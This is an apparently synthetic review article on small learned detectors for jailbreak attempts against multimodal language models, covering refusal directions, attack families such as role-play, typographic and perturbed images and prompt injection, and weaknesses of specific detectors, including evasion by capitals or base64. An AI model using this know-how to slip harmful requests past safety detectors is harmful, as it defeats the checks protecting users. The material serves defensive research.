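# Detecting jailbreak attempts in multimodal language models with lightweight learned detectors

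## What these detectors look for and how they are scored

A multimodal language model, also called a VLM, LVLM or MLLM in research papers, accepts images as well as text. Its developers train it to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak attempt is an input built to make it answer one of them anyway. The attempt can be in the text, the image, or the combination of the two. A detector scores each input to a model, called the protected model, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Lightweight learned detectors are small and need little computation. They can be compact classifiers, statistical tests on the numbers a model computes internally, or short trained additions to its input.

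### How an image reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector called an embedding. Images must also be converted into vectors that the model can process. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, describe the usual design as a vision encoder, a projection and a language model in sequence. The standard example is *LLaVA*, an open model that many later ones copy. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, the image first passes through CLIP, an encoder already trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP returns a grid of feature vectors, one for each small square of the image. A trained matrix then converts each feature vector into a vector of the same length as a word embedding, and the language model processes these visual tokens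 in one sequence with the user's words.

Later versions changed little of this. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the projection as a small neural network instead of the single matrix. The encoder in *LLaVA-SP* (2025), a descendant of LLaVA, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 squares, 24 on each side, of 14 by 14 pixels. A question of a dozen words adds perhaps twenty tokens to that. Most of the language model's input in such a case therefore comes through a channel that was added after its developers trained it to refuse.

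### Why refusals learned on text may not carry over

According to D'Incà and colleagues, multimodal models mostly inherit their safety from the language model inside them, because unsafe examples with images are much harder to collect than unsafe text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) attributes the resulting weakness to mismatched generalisation, which means that the model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover.

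*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the effect by counting how often six models refused the unsafe requests in 972 paired samples from MM-SafetyBench. This test set expresses the same request once as text and once as text with an image.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56% | 0.62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% |
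| Llama-3.2-Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% |

Vagueness in the version with an image cannot explain most of the drop. Zhang and colleagues had the two commercial models judge whether both versions of each request meant the same, and each found that they did in at least 97% of cases. When the four open models did not refuse, on average 92% of their answers engaged with the unsafe request in full or in part, which suggests that they understood what the user wanted. A language model judged these answers too, but the margin is wide enough to support the conclusion.

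To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues examined the models' hidden states. A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer while it processes an input. The hidden state of the last token, just before the answer begins, matters most for detection. In these models each position can draw only on the positions before it, so only the last can draw on the entire input, including the image. Using text alone, they computed the direction in which the last-token hidden states of refused requests differ from those of harmless ones. They then took 50 harmless inputs with images per model and pushed the hidden state along that direction. The models refused between 68% and 92% of these inputs. A push of the same size in the opposite direction, or at right angles, produced refusals in at most 18%.

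The refusal mechanism still works when an image is present, but harmful inputs with images often fail to trigger it because their hidden states fall short of the point where refusals begin. On Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of the harmful text inputs passed that point, compared with 42.59% of the versions with an image. The point is a rough estimate, based on the median over 20 harmless inputs for each kind of input.

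D'Incà and colleagues also found a displacement, but a different one. In Gemma 3, the hidden states of both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly along the refusal direction derived from text, so that direction hardly separated them. Separation was also poor in Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. It improved when the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of randomly coloured images, which have visual form but no meaning. Harmless inputs drifted towards refusal in this study, whereas harmful inputs drifted towards the harmless side in the other. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the models differ and so do the tasks (D'Incà and colleagues asked for captions, while MM-SafetyBench puts a harmful question beside the image). In both studies, an image moves the hidden state whatever it depicts, so a detector boundary fitted to text can be badly placed for images.

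The distance between image and text embeddings also seems to matter. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger distance more often give unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and that this distance arises in pretraining and remains after fine-tuning.

### Four things that often share one label

Papers on detection tend to sort inputs into "benign" and "malicious", but "malicious" covers several kinds of input. One is the plainly harmful request, which openly asks for something the model should refuse. A well-trained model can refuse such a request without help.

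A jailbreak attempt adds something to a request to get past the model's refusal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) lists jailbreaking among those in which the attacker is also the user.

A prompt injection targets the instructions of the application running the model. The attacker may type it in directly. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in a web page or document that the model will process for another user, who is then the victim. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a guide from a software-security foundation, warns that attackers can also hide injections in images.

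Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST notes that the two can overlap, since an injected instruction can itself carry a jailbreak. The difference matters for detection because an injection can use ordinary wording and mention nothing harmful. It is an attack because it comes from someone with no authority to instruct the application, so a detector that has learned to recognise dangerous topics may miss it. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) define the two threats separately in *SALLIE*, a detector for both, but pool them into a single malicious class for training.

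The term "perturbed image" describes a technique rather than an aim. The image's maker runs an optimisation procedure that changes the pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to alter the model's behaviour. A perturbed image can be part of a jailbreak or an injection, or it can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. This last use is older, and NIST describes it using the term "adversarial example".

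The test data mix these categories. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests its detectors on 900 malicious inputs, 200 of which are openly worded requests from XSTest. Detection rates on such a mixture partly measure how well a detector recognises harmful subjects. XSTest also supplies 250 of the benign inputs, which sound alarming but are harmless, so a detector that reacts to vocabulary alone scores worse on them.

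### The main families of attack

Text attacks fall roughly into those written by people and those found by automated search. In role-play, the best-known written attack, the attacker assigns the model a persona whose habits conflict with its safety rules. NIST puts role-play under "competing objectives" because it sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Other written attacks put a request into an encoding or a language that safety training did not cover. Automated searches score candidate strings by how far they push the model towards compliance, and the resulting optimised text can look like gibberish. Some attackers also spread an attempt over several conversation turns, each innocuous by itself.

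Images add at least three more kinds of attack. A typographic image contains the instruction as visible text, which the vision encoder can read but a filter on the typed prompt never receives. A perturbed image attacks the model through changes to its pixels. An attacker can also split the intent, so that the text refers to something that only the image supplies. A text filter and an image filter may then each correctly pass their half, and only a detector that processes both together can identify the harm.

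A detector built around one family of attacks often fails on others. Hua and colleagues criticise methods that transform an input and check whether the model still behaves the same way on these grounds. They judge that JailGuard, CIDER and MirrorCheck work only against optimised attacks, and that ECSO and MLLM-Protector work only against images related to the content of the request. These limits arise because altering an image tends to break a finely tuned perturbation, while a sentence written across the image survives a good deal of alteration.

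### What "lightweight" means, and where a detector can sit

"Lightweight" has no agreed definition. In practice it means that a detector has few trained parameters, needs at most one forward pass through a large model (a single run of the input through the model's layers), and reaches a decision before the model generates an answer. Generating an answer requires a further step for every token, so a method that waits for one or more replies needs far more computation. JailGuard, for example, compares the model's responses to several altered copies of the input. GradSafe needs a gradient computation, which means running the model backwards as well as forwards.

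The trained part of the detectors built by Hua and colleagues is a network of somewhat over a million parameters, while the version of LLaVA it protects has about seven billion. One forward pass of LLaVA took 0.638 seconds on their hardware, and their two detectors added 0.026 and 0.036 seconds, or 4.0% and 5.5%. Those percentages assume that the hidden states come from the protected model, in a pass the operator would run anyway. An operator without access to the model's interior must run a second model to obtain hidden states, and that entire pass adds to the detection time.

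Access to the protected model also determines where the detector can go. It can sit outside the model, as a separate classifier that receives the raw text and image or their embeddings from an encoder such as CLIP. This works with any model, including one the operator can reach only through a commercial interface. The detector can instead take the protected model's hidden states as input, which requires control of the model but uses what it has already computed about the text and image. The detector can also be placed in the input as a soft prompt, which is one or more trained vectors among the token embeddings of a model whose weights stay fixed.

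The designer of a hidden-state detector must choose which token and which layer to read. Hua and colleagues found that the last token worked better than an average over all tokens, which dilutes the signal, and Azov and colleagues found the same in three of the four settings they compared. Hua and colleagues also found that safe and unsafe inputs separate most clearly in the middle layers. Each vector there has 4,096 numbers in LLaVA, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and much of the design work goes into reducing the vector to a single score.

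### Error rates, and what they hide

Once a threshold is set, every input falls into one of four groups: attacks the detector flags (true positives, TP), attacks it misses (false negatives, FN), benign inputs it flags (false positives, FP) and benign inputs it passes (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are calculated from these counts.

- The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of attacks flagged: TP / (TP + FN).
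- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs flagged: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks: TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A detector with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The pair of error rates at a given threshold is called the operating point. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

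TPR and FPR do not depend on how common attacks are. Precision and F1 do, and heavily. Suppose that 100,000 inputs arrive, that 100 of them are attacks, and that the detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 95 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign inputs, which is 999. Of 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9%. F1 comes to 0.16. Now take the same detector, with the same threshold, to a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. It flags 950 and 10, precision is 99%, and F1 is 0.97. (Plain accuracy misleads in the other direction: on the stream of 100,000, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.)

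Research test sets are much closer to the second case. Hua and colleagues use 1,000 benign inputs and 900 malicious ones, though they acknowledge that most real requests are benign. Their best AUROC on LLaVA, 98.6%, came with a TPR of 97.2% and an FPR of 15.2%, at a threshold they chose to balance the two kinds of error. In the stream above, those rates would mean about 15,000 false alarms and 97 attacks caught. Hua and colleagues say that an operator can set the threshold for an FPR below 1%, and that the high AUROC indicates the TPR would remain high.

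The first half of this reply is right, but the second does not follow from AUROC alone. A detector could rank 2% of benign inputs above every attack and the other 98% below every attack. Its AUROC would be 0.98, yet it would catch no attacks at an FPR of 1%. Real score distributions are rarely this extreme, but ruling out the problem requires a TPR reported at a stated low FPR. Azov and colleagues partly address this by choosing thresholds that keep the FPR on validation data at or below 0.1%. At that rate, if the TPR somehow stayed at 95%, about half of the alarms in the example would be real.

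### The test sets, and the attackers behind them

Four datasets recur throughout this literature. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with related images. FigStep consists of typographic images that carry harmful instructions. JailbreakV-28K is large and combines text attacks first devised for language models, images related to the request, and typographic images like those in FigStep. Researchers use MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images, for benign examples.

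JailbreakV-28K includes FigStep's type of image, so if a detector is trained on the whole dataset, a good score on FigStep is little evidence that it can detect new attacks. Hua and colleagues avoid this problem by training on two of the attack types in JailbreakV-28K and testing on the FigStep type, which is then a held-out attack, meaning a type absent from the training data. The benign examples need to be chosen as carefully as the attacks, because if every attack in a test is a picture of text and every benign input is a photograph, a detector can score well by recognising pictures of text.

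All of these are fixed attacks. Somebody assembled them in advance, without regard to the detector under test, and they stay the same however the detector responds. An adaptive attacker designs the input with the detector in mind. Such an attacker is white-box if they know the detector's internals, its weights and threshold included, and black-box if they can only submit inputs and observe its decisions or scores. NIST recognises a range of gray-box cases between the two, for instance an attacker who knows the architecture and not the weights. (Papers on detection also use "white-box" for a detector that needs access to the protected model's hidden states. That is a statement about the defender, and it implies nothing about what the attacker knows.)

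A held-out attack tests whether a detector generalises to something unfamiliar, which is easier than withstanding someone who is trying to defeat it. NIST points out that defences against perturbed images have repeatedly done well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and it asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks. Images help such an attacker because pixel values vary almost continuously and gradient methods apply to them directly. However, a detector makes the attacker's task harder because the input must pass the detector and still draw the forbidden answer from the protected model, and a change that achieves the first can spoil the second. When a detector is in place, the attack success rate should therefore count only attempts that do both.

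## Small stand-alone classifiers for text, and their extension to images

The simplest detector to add to a model is a separate classifier, often called a guard, that receives only the user's text. Many of the best-known guards are language models with billions of parameters that generate their verdict token by token. Smaller classifiers compute a score directly, and some researchers have extended them to images.

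### A guard with 0.3 billion parameters

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built GLiGuard from DeBERTa-v3-base, a bidirectional encoder. Each token in such an encoder draws on all the others, including those after it, so a cue late in the prompt can change how the encoder represents the beginning.

GLiGuard's input includes the list of possible labels. For a safety check, the input starts with the name of the task and the labels "safe" and "unsafe", each preceded by a marker token. A separator and the prompt follow. The encoder processes the whole input at once, so the vector at each marker reflects its label, the other label and the whole prompt. A two-layer network shared by all labels then converts each vector into a score.

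For the safety task, GLiGuard returns only the label with the higher score. Two other tasks, which sort prompts into 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies, allow several labels, and GLiGuard returns every label whose probability is at least 0.5. An operator can run any combination of tasks in one forward pass.

Fixed rules combine the results. If the harm task returns anything but "benign", the prompt counts as unsafe even when the safety task labeled it safe. This rule can only add flags, so it catches more harmful prompts but also raises more false alarms. Adding the harm categories raised the average F1 on five prompt benchmarks from 87.0 to 87.7. Adding the jailbreak strategies instead raised it only to 87.2, and adding both raised it to 87.3. With both, F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset fell from 73.0 to 66.9. Zaratiana and colleagues therefore left the jailbreak task out of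 the verdict in their main results.

The training labels may explain why the jailbreak task added so little. GPT-4.1 assigned strategies only to prompts already labeled "unsafe", and every safe prompt received the label "benign" by default. The classifier therefore learned much the same distinction from both tasks, except that the jailbreak task also divided unsafe prompts by strategy.

The table compares GLiGuard with the six larger guards in the same tests. Two of the five prompt benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, consist largely of clearly harmful or adversarial prompts, so they are of little use for measuring false alarms. The fourth column averages the other three benchmarks.

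| Guard | Parameters | Prompt F1, five sets | Prompt F1, without those two | Response F1, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 89.4 | 82.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 88.7 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 88.0 | 80.6 | 82.4 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 87.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 84.6 | 83.1 | 75.9 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 12B | 82.5 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 |

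GLiGuard's average score is close to those of the best guards with or without the two test sets made up mostly of harmful examples, but leaving those sets out moves NemoGuard from fifth place to first. One of the remaining three sets, WildGuardTest, comes from the same project as GLiGuard's training data, so it tests GLiGuard on fairly familiar material.

GLiGuard's speed advantage is large but depends on which model it is compared with. For a 64-token prompt on one A100 processor, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard-8B took 426. ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard-8B but took 85 milliseconds, because it generates a single word. Much of the gap between GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard therefore comes from the length of Qwen3Guard's written verdict.

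Zaratiana and colleagues also inspected some of the errors by hand. Many false positives came from alarming words in harmless contexts, such as "burn it down" in a remark about money. GLiGuard also flagged a request for marketing help that opened by telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The prompts it missed included harmful requests inside long fictional narratives or role-play. In other cases the benchmark's label looked doubtful, and they conclude that the true error rates are lower than the measured ones. They don't report how many such cases they found, so the size of the correction is unknown. All nine benchmarks are fixed, and none of the prompts was written to get past GLiGuard.

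### What happens outside the training distribution

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) examined how classifiers of about this size behave on unfamiliar prompts. They mainly asked whether LoRA trains a prompt classifier as well as full fine-tuning does. Full fine-tuning updates all 396 million of the model's weights. LoRA freezes those weights and adds the product of two narrow trained matrices to each selected weight matrix. The trained matrices contain about 8 million values in total.

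Alderete and colleagues used two 400-million-parameter models from the Ettin family that share their pretraining data and recipe, an encoder and a decoder (a model that processes text from left to right, as chat models do). They gave each a classification head, a small added network that outputs a score for "safe" and one for "unsafe". They also trained separate versions of the decoder to write a one-word verdict or a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. They trained each of these four versions with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which made eight classifiers. Each classifier was trained 15 times from different random seeds (nine times for those that write a reason) on 29,095 labelled prompts from Aegis 2.0.

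For comparison, they prompted Ministral 3 8B, a general model about twenty times larger, to classify prompts without training it for the task. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of benign prompts passed. Random guessing scores 50%. OR-Bench, in the last column below, supplied 15,000 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

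| Classifier | Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 in capitals | WildJailbreak | OR-Bench benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6% | 69.0% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, head, full | 84.6% | 75.3% | 69.6% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0% | 60.5% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, head, full | 80.8% | 57.6% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7% | 62.3% | 55.7% | 66.0% |
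| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3% | 62.2% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 74.4% | 69.0% | 29.1% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6% | 74.1% | 68.7% | 34.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, prompted | 76.8% | – | 77.7% | 2.6% |

The training method made little difference. When the classifiers learned only the label, full fine-tuning scored two to three points higher than LoRA, but on the encoder this lead disappeared once the same search chose both learning rates. Training the LoRA decoder to write a reason after its verdict raised its score by 4.0 points, even though the reason comes too late to influence the verdict. Training it to write a fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain, so the extra length alone does not explain the improvement.

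Every small classifier beat the larger prompted model's verdict on Aegis 2.0, but they trailed it by 8.1 to 23.2 points on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes adversarial rewrites of harmful and harmless requests. They also flagged between 27% and 66% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the larger model flagged 2.6%. The larger model caught 94.7% of a matching set of toxic prompts, so its low rate on the harmless ones did not come from flagging few prompts overall.

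Changing the threshold would not fix the classifiers with a head. Their AUROC on WildJailbreak was between 0.56 and 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the larger model. When Alderete and colleagues set each threshold to match the larger model's true positive rate, these classifiers flagged 20% to 50% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, while the larger model flagged under 5%.

Several things favour the larger model. Its pretraining data may have included these public datasets, and it comes from another model family. The Aegis training set repeats some unsafe prompts, which may have made the small classifiers more likely to flag prompts. The decoders that write a verdict received only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, and 81% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts are longer than that. But the classifiers with a head received 256 tokens, enough for four-fifths of those prompts, and did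 no better as a group. The experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of training on a single dataset. It does show that a classifier can score well on familiar data and still detect jailbreaks poorly.

On one set of forum posts, however, the small classifiers with a head ranked the posts about as well as the larger model did, or slightly better. These posts are labelled by whether they are jailbreak templates, regardless of whether they contain a harmful request. About a third of them also appear in the Aegis training data, which weakens the result, but it is consistent with GLiGuard's false alarms on jailbreak-style openings. Such classifiers may detect the form of an attack more reliably than the harm in it.

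Putting the familiar Aegis prompts entirely in upper case lowered balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 points, although the correct label did not change in any of the ten examples checked by hand. The fully fine-tuned decoder with a head fell furthest, from 80.8% to 57.6%. Balanced accuracy does not show how much of the drop came from missed harmful prompts and how much from false alarms, but a user can type in capitals without knowing anything about the classifier. Alderete and colleagues wrote no new attacks and tested no adaptive attacker, so their jailbreak figures come from prompts written without these classifiers in mind.

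### Requests whose harmful part is in the image

Better training on text cannot help a text classifier detect harm that depends on the image. If a user asks the same question about two images, one that makes it harmless and one that makes it harmful, the classifier receives the same words both times and must return the same score. At any threshold, it either misses the attack or flags the benign input. On a test set made entirely of such pairs, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

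*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) names three benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, RTVLM and VLSBench, in which the question looks harmless until it is combined with its image. The problem is milder for typographic images, because an operator can extract the written words and pass them to the text classifier. A photograph contains no words to extract. A captioning model could describe it, but the operator would have to run a second model, and the classifier would still miss whatever the caption left out.

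GLiGuard's errors include a text-only counterpart. Some short fragments in Aegis 2.0, such as "Yes, that is the one", carry the label "unsafe" because of earlier turns in the conversation. GLiGuard received the fragment alone and passed it, as almost any classifier would. An image that the classifier never receives is missing context of the same kind. (Azov and colleagues included text-only baselines when they tested SALLIE on image attacks.)

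### OMNIGUARD: choosing a layer where the modalities align

Verma and colleagues give the classifier access to the image by training it on a multimodal model's hidden states. OMNIGUARD therefore stands alone only in the sense that it is a separate small network. It needs a model whose interior the operator can reach. (It has no connection with *OmniGuard* (2025), a family of guard models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that reason about text, images, video and audio before giving a verdict.)

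The idea behind it is that some layers represent content in much the same way whatever form it arrives in. If a question in English and its translation into Thai produce similar vectors at some layer, a classifier that has learned to recognise harmful English there should also work on Thai. Verma and colleagues find this layer with a measure they call the U-Score. They represent each input by the average of its token vectors at a given layer and compare two inputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Then:

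U-Score = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of non-matching pairs

A matching pair is a sentence and its translation, an image and its caption, or a recording and its transcript. The second term is needed because all vectors at a layer may point in roughly the same direction, which would make even unrelated inputs look similar. The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 in Llama 3.3 70B for languages, layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B for images, and layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni for speech. At the chosen layer, a network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units learns to separate harmful inputs from benign ones, while the large model's weights stay fixed.

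The evidence for choosing a layer by U-Score is limited. On four toxicity datasets, the chosen layer, 57, gave an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 64.4% for layer 10, 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer. All three alternatives are far from the middle of the model, so the comparison does not show that the U-Score works better than picking a middle layer. Verma and colleagues report no such comparison for images or speech.

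For text, OMNIGUARD averaged 86.4% accuracy on six multilingual benchmarks, against 83.2% for PolyGuard, the best of the larger guards. Verma and colleagues also tested transfer across 73 languages, 20 of them artificial ones such as simple ciphers. Trained on half of the languages, the classifier reached 81.9% on the rest, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard trained on the same half. It transferred much less well to a new type of attack. On harmful requests disguised as program code, its accuracy was near 50% until it was given a few examples of each format, which raised it close to 100%.

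The image classifier learned from 3,024 harmful image-question pairs and 517 benign ones. It averaged 95.4% over six image benchmarks, compared with 88.7% for VLMGuard trained on the same data and 47.4% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. On the three benchmarks whose questions look harmless, it detected 99.8% (MM-SafetyBench), 92.2% (VLSBench) and 89.0% (RTVLM).

These numbers are less informative than they appear. All the image test sets consist of harmful requests, so "accuracy" here is a true positive rate, reported without a false positive rate. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. Every benign training example came from one dataset, MM-Vet v2, so the classifier may partly have learned to flag whatever doesn't resemble it. Testing the same questions with harmless images would show whether it did. The perfect score on FigStep is also weak evidence, because most of the harmful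 training data came from JailbreakV-28K, which overlaps with FigStep.

OMNIGUARD detected every attack in typographic images whose text had been rotated or mirrored, but only 0.4% of attacks when the text was in base64, an encoding that turns it into a string of letters and digits. The low rate on base64 shows that the classifier does not flag everything. Verma and colleagues point out that the method depends on the underlying model understanding its input. If the model cannot decode such an image, it probably cannot answer the hidden request either, so missing the attack would do little harm. Verma and colleagues did not measure how often Molmo-7B answered these requests.

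Average accuracy on speech was 93.1%. Verma and colleagues made the training audio by running English prompts through a speech synthesiser, and they used the same synthesiser for much of the test audio. They knew of no other audio detector to compare theirs with.

Classification took 0.04 seconds on AdvBench prompts, compared with 4.85 seconds for DuoGuard, the fastest of the other guards. The 0.04 seconds covers only the small network, so most of the speed advantage disappears when the protected model's hidden states are not available.

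The experiments do not show whether detection transfers between modalities. Verma and colleagues trained separate classifiers for text, images and speech, each on a different model. They never trained a classifier on text and tested it on images, though a representation common to both should make this possible. They tested only across languages for the transfer that the U-Score is meant to identify. They used fixed benchmarks and did not test against an adaptive attacker.

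### J-DAPT: adapting a general detector to robots

A classifier can also receive the image through a separate encoder, so it does not need access to the protected model. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (Marchiori, Sinha et al., 2025) applies this approach to robots controlled by a multimodal language model. An instruction that is harmless in a chat can be dangerous when a car or a walking robot carries it out, and there are few examples of such attacks to train on. The paper's detector, J-DAPT, therefore learns from general jailbreak data, and the only robot data it uses is benign.

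CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, converts the text and the camera frames into vectors. A cross-attention layer then compares each text vector with the image vectors and returns an average of the image vectors, weighted by how well they match. Marchiori and colleagues train this layer to reproduce the mean of the text and image vectors, so it learns nothing about safety at this stage. They then freeze it and join its output to the original text and image vectors.

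The adaptation to robots has two parts. First, a small classifier learns to distinguish the general data from the robot data, and general examples that resemble the robot data get more weight in training. Then a method called CORAL matches the correlations in the general embeddings to those in the robot data. It multiplies the general embeddings by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix (the table of how each pair of dimensions varies together) to remove their correlations, then by the square root of the robot data's covariance matrix to add the robot data's correlations. The jailbreak classifier trains on these weighted and transformed examples.

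The tests covered a self-driving car, a ship and a four-legged robot on a construction site, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe inputs. Before adaptation, a classifier using only the text reached an accuracy of 56.2% for the car, 73.0% for the ship and 57.2% for the robot. Simply appending the image embedding changed these figures to 52.2%, 53.0% and 57.8%. Adding the image therefore made detection worse for the car and the ship, and for the ship it removed nearly all of the advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

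J-DAPT stopped 98.85% of the attacks on average when it used both fusion and adaptation, and neither was enough alone. A decision took about 0.08 seconds, roughly a tenth of the time the fastest language model of comparable accuracy needed. Marchiori and colleagues report no separate false positive rate. In their comparison with prompted language models, two small models scored between 0% and 20%, although a model that never flagged anything would score 50% on an evenly split test. The scores may therefore cover only attacks, in which case J-DAPT's 100% in the same comparison does not measure false alarms.

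There is also reason to doubt that the classifier detects harm. In the general training data, every safe example is a question about an everyday photograph and every unsafe one comes from JailbreakV-28K. In the car test, the safe questions came from existing driving datasets, while language models wrote the unsafe ones. A classifier could do well on both by recognising writing style. The ship test is fairer in this respect because a language model wrote its safe instructions too.

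When Marchiori and colleagues replaced CLIP with BLIP, accuracy in the car test fell to 0%, which strengthens the doubt. The detector separated the two groups perfectly but got every label wrong, so it had found some difference between them other than the one it was trained to find. They observe that reversing the labels would make accuracy perfect. An operator could notice the reversal, since the detector would be flagging all the benign data from the robot.

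The attacks were entirely in the text. Marchiori and colleagues assume an attacker who can write instructions to the robot, possibly with full knowledge of its model, but cannot alter the camera images or the surroundings. J-DAPT uses the image as context for judging an instruction, and its results do not show that it would detect a typographic or perturbed image. RoboPAIR, the automated method that produced the jailbreaks, searched for prompts that succeed against the robot's model but did not optimise them against J-DAPT, so J-DAPT remains untested against an attacker with access to its scores.

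## JailDAM and VLMGuard: learning without labelled attacks

The image detectors in the previous section learned from labelled attacks. Datasets of such attacks take work to build and cover only the attacks people know about. OMNIGUARD, for instance, needed examples of each format before it could reliably detect harmful requests disguised as program code.

Benign inputs are much easier to collect than attacks. A detector could learn from these alone and flag anything that looks different, which would in principle let it catch new attacks. This approach, called one-class detection, assumes that attacks look unusual and that harmless inputs don't.

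### How JailDAM scores an input

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-class detector for operators who have a written policy on harmful content but no collection of attacks. The detector uses CLIP embeddings, so it needs no access to the protected model. It is designed to detect images that carry or illustrate a harmful request, such as typographic images, but not perturbed images.

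JailDAM represents its safety policy as a memory of unsafe concepts. To build it, Nian and colleagues asked GPT-4o for short phrases naming each harm category's typical features, broader classes and common settings. The phrases for privacy include "data breaches" and "tracking pixels". CLIP converts every phrase into a vector, and these vectors make up the memory. They chose 40 phrases per category. Performance improved sharply as the number grew from 5 to 15, then levelled off, and declined slightly beyond 40.

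When an input arrives, CLIP encodes its text and its image separately. JailDAM then compares each of the two embeddings with every vector in the memory:

Z = softmax(E · Pᵀ / √d)

Here E is the embedding, P is the memory and d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. JailDAM joins the weights for the text and the image into one list. The next stage receives only this list, which describes the input by the unsafe concepts it resembles most.

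The weights then go into an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It trains only on benign inputs, so it learns to rebuild the patterns of weights they produce. An attack should produce an unfamiliar pattern, which the autoencoder rebuilds badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the rebuilt ones.

JailDAM uses the memory to represent inputs but learns what counts as normal only from the benign examples, so resembling an unsafe concept does not in itself raise an input's score. A harmless question about data breaches can pass if the benign training data produced similar patterns, but JailDAM can still flag a harmless input with an unusual pattern.

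JailDAM also updates its memory during use. It subtracts a weighted sum of the most similar memory vectors from a new input's embedding, then replaces the least-used vector with the remainder, which should capture whatever the existing concepts miss. According to the paper's main text, a strong match with one concept triggers this update because it suggests that the input is harmful. The caption of the overview diagram gives the opposite condition, a weak match. In either case, the input changes the memory without anyone confirming that it is harmful.

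Updating the memory raised AUROC by 2 to 11 percentage points on all three attack sets. However, attacks made up 528 of the 746 test inputs, so most of the inputs that could change the memory were attacks, whereas in ordinary traffic nearly all would be benign. A user might also be able to degrade the memory on purpose, which Nian and colleagues did not test.

### The published result and two simpler detectors

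JailDAM's main test drew its attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K, and its benign inputs from MM-Vet. Overall AUROC was 95.5%, ten points above GradSafe, the next best method. Training took 15 minutes, and the detector classified inputs about 60 times faster than the next fastest method. The figures for JailbreakV-28K are not entirely consistent, since the main results give 94.7% but the experiment on memory updating gives 87.3% with updating switched on.

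Nian and colleagues also built a defence that, when JailDAM flags an input, adds an instruction to refuse. GPT-4o-mini refused 48% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks on its own and 98% with the defence. The weakest result was on CogVLM, which still answered a quarter of the JailbreakV-28K attacks.

Hua and colleagues then tried much simpler one-class detectors on the same protocol. They used 414 benign inputs for training, 80% of MM-Vet v2, and tested on the remaining 20% along with the three attack sets. Neither of their detectors learned from any attacks. One scores an input by its distance to the nearest benign training examples. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance:

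D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the vector for the input, μ is the average of the benign vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where benign inputs vary little. Estimated from only 414 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, Σ has no inverse, so Hua and colleagues regularised it, which means they adjusted the estimate to make it invertible.

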